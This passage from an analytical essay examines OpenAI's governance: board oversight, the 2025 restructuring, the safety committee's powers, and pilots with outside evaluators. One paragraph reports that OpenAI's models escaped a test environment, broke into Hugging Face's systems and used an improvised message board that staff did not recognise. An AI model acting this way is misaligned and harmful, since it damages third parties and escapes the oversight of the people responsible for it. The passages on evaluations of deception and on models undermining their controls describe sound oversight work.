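Zilis voted for the 2023 deal and was also a director when OpenAI made the 2021 deal, though her vote on that one is unconfirmed. Her later change of mind about Microsoft is understandable, since terms that look harmless while everyone gets along can look different in a crisis. Still, a director's duty of care includes asking what an investor could do in a crisis, and that duty also applied to Toner and McCauley, who were on the board that approved the 2023 deal.

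Whether the nonprofit got a fair price is a separate question. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. Schizer thought OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it got in return. Coates disputed that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly and said some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis. An independent valuation prepared for the directors before their 2023 vote would be strong evidence against Schizer's view, but it is unclear whether they had one.

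### Regulation or a better board

McCauley concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. She said that if "it all comes down to one CEO making those decisions" and the public good is at stake, "that's very suboptimal". A regulator has some advantages over the board she sat on. It can demand documents and impose fines, and a company's employees can't get rid of it by threatening to resign.

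Verfassungsblog (2026) published a related argument that rules about AI products, like those in the EU's AI Act, can't cover the choices made inside AI companies. It cited OpenAI's history as evidence that voluntary safeguards are fragile under commercial pressure. On this view, governments would have to regulate how the companies govern themselves as well as what they sell.

The contrary view is that OpenAI needed a better-run board. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reported that experts blamed the episode more on poor governance than on the legal advice the directors received. A more experienced board could have avoided most of the mistakes in Altman's dismissal without any new law.

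This argument is persuasive about November 2023 but less so about the years before it. Skilled part-time directors would still have had no staff of their own and would have faced the same investor with the same computers. The public also has no say in whether the next board will be a good one.

Regulators have information problems too, because they often rely on what companies report. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large AI developer breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, also found that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with this law commits it to less than its older safety policy did. Companies that choose their own commitments can reduce their legal risk by promising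 less.

### Oversight since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it, and Microsoft received 27%. The nonprofit keeps control through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

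OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who then agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. On questions of safety and security, the for-profit arm's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

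The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which is separate from the Deployment Safety Board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also called for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit arm's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit arm's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

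Jurors heard little about these conditions, because Gonzalez Rogers disallowed most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the attorneys general's role.

LAist reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Weissman's claim was too strong even then, since the board had dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023, although Altman's reinstatement somewhat supports his argument.

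Kolter gave a better answer at the trial, testifying that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is an improvement on 2022, when the outside directors learned about ChatGPT after it was public. His testimony would be more informative if OpenAI said which models the committee had delayed and why.

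The committee may lack the means to use its powers fully. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit arm. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the for-profit arm "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but it's an odd description of a body with the power to halt releases.

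The two boards also have nearly the same members. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. His appointment met a condition that the nonprofit have a second director who doesn't sit on the for-profit arm's board. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. Directors in both roles may get better information about the business than Toner and McCauley did, but they have to supervise decisions they helped to make.

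An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 tested these arrangements. The company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some employees had noticed AI agents using an improvised message board as early as May but had not understood what this meant. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack. It later said the safety committee would oversee the investigation, but it is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

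Candor from Altman would not have been enough for the board to oversee the company, because a chief executive can't tell directors about something his own staff have not recognized. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

OpenAI took a step in that direction on 16 November 2026, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside groups, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may also publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal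 tests for behavior such as deception.

In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

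### Would the board hear about another ChatGPT?

None of the published arrangements clearly requires OpenAI to tell the nonprofit board before it launches a product like ChatGPT.

| Arrangement | Would it have forced notice of ChatGPT? |
|---|---|
| 21 days' written notice to California's attorney general | No. It covers a change of control, the mission, the nonprofit's share rights or a move out of California |
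| Advance notice to Delaware's attorney general | No. It covers significant changes in corporate governance |
| Kolter's access to the for-profit arm's board | Only if managers told that board first |
| The safety committee's approval right | Possibly, if the launch counted as a safety or security matter |
| Outside assessors | No. They study models and safety tests, and the pilots are temporary |

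The committee's approval right comes closest to covering a release like ChatGPT's, because the committee's authority includes "model development and deployment", and opening a chatbot to the public is deployment in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it defines "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain could not establish what the right covers in practice. ChatGPT used a version of a model that developers already had, so managers could have argued that it needed no new review. Even if they had sent it to the committee, the notice would have gone to a few directors, not necessarily the whole board.

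A much simpler rule would have covered it by requiring management to tell every director in writing before opening a new product to the public. Directors wouldn't need a veto, and managers wouldn't have to decide whether the product was dangerous enough to mention.
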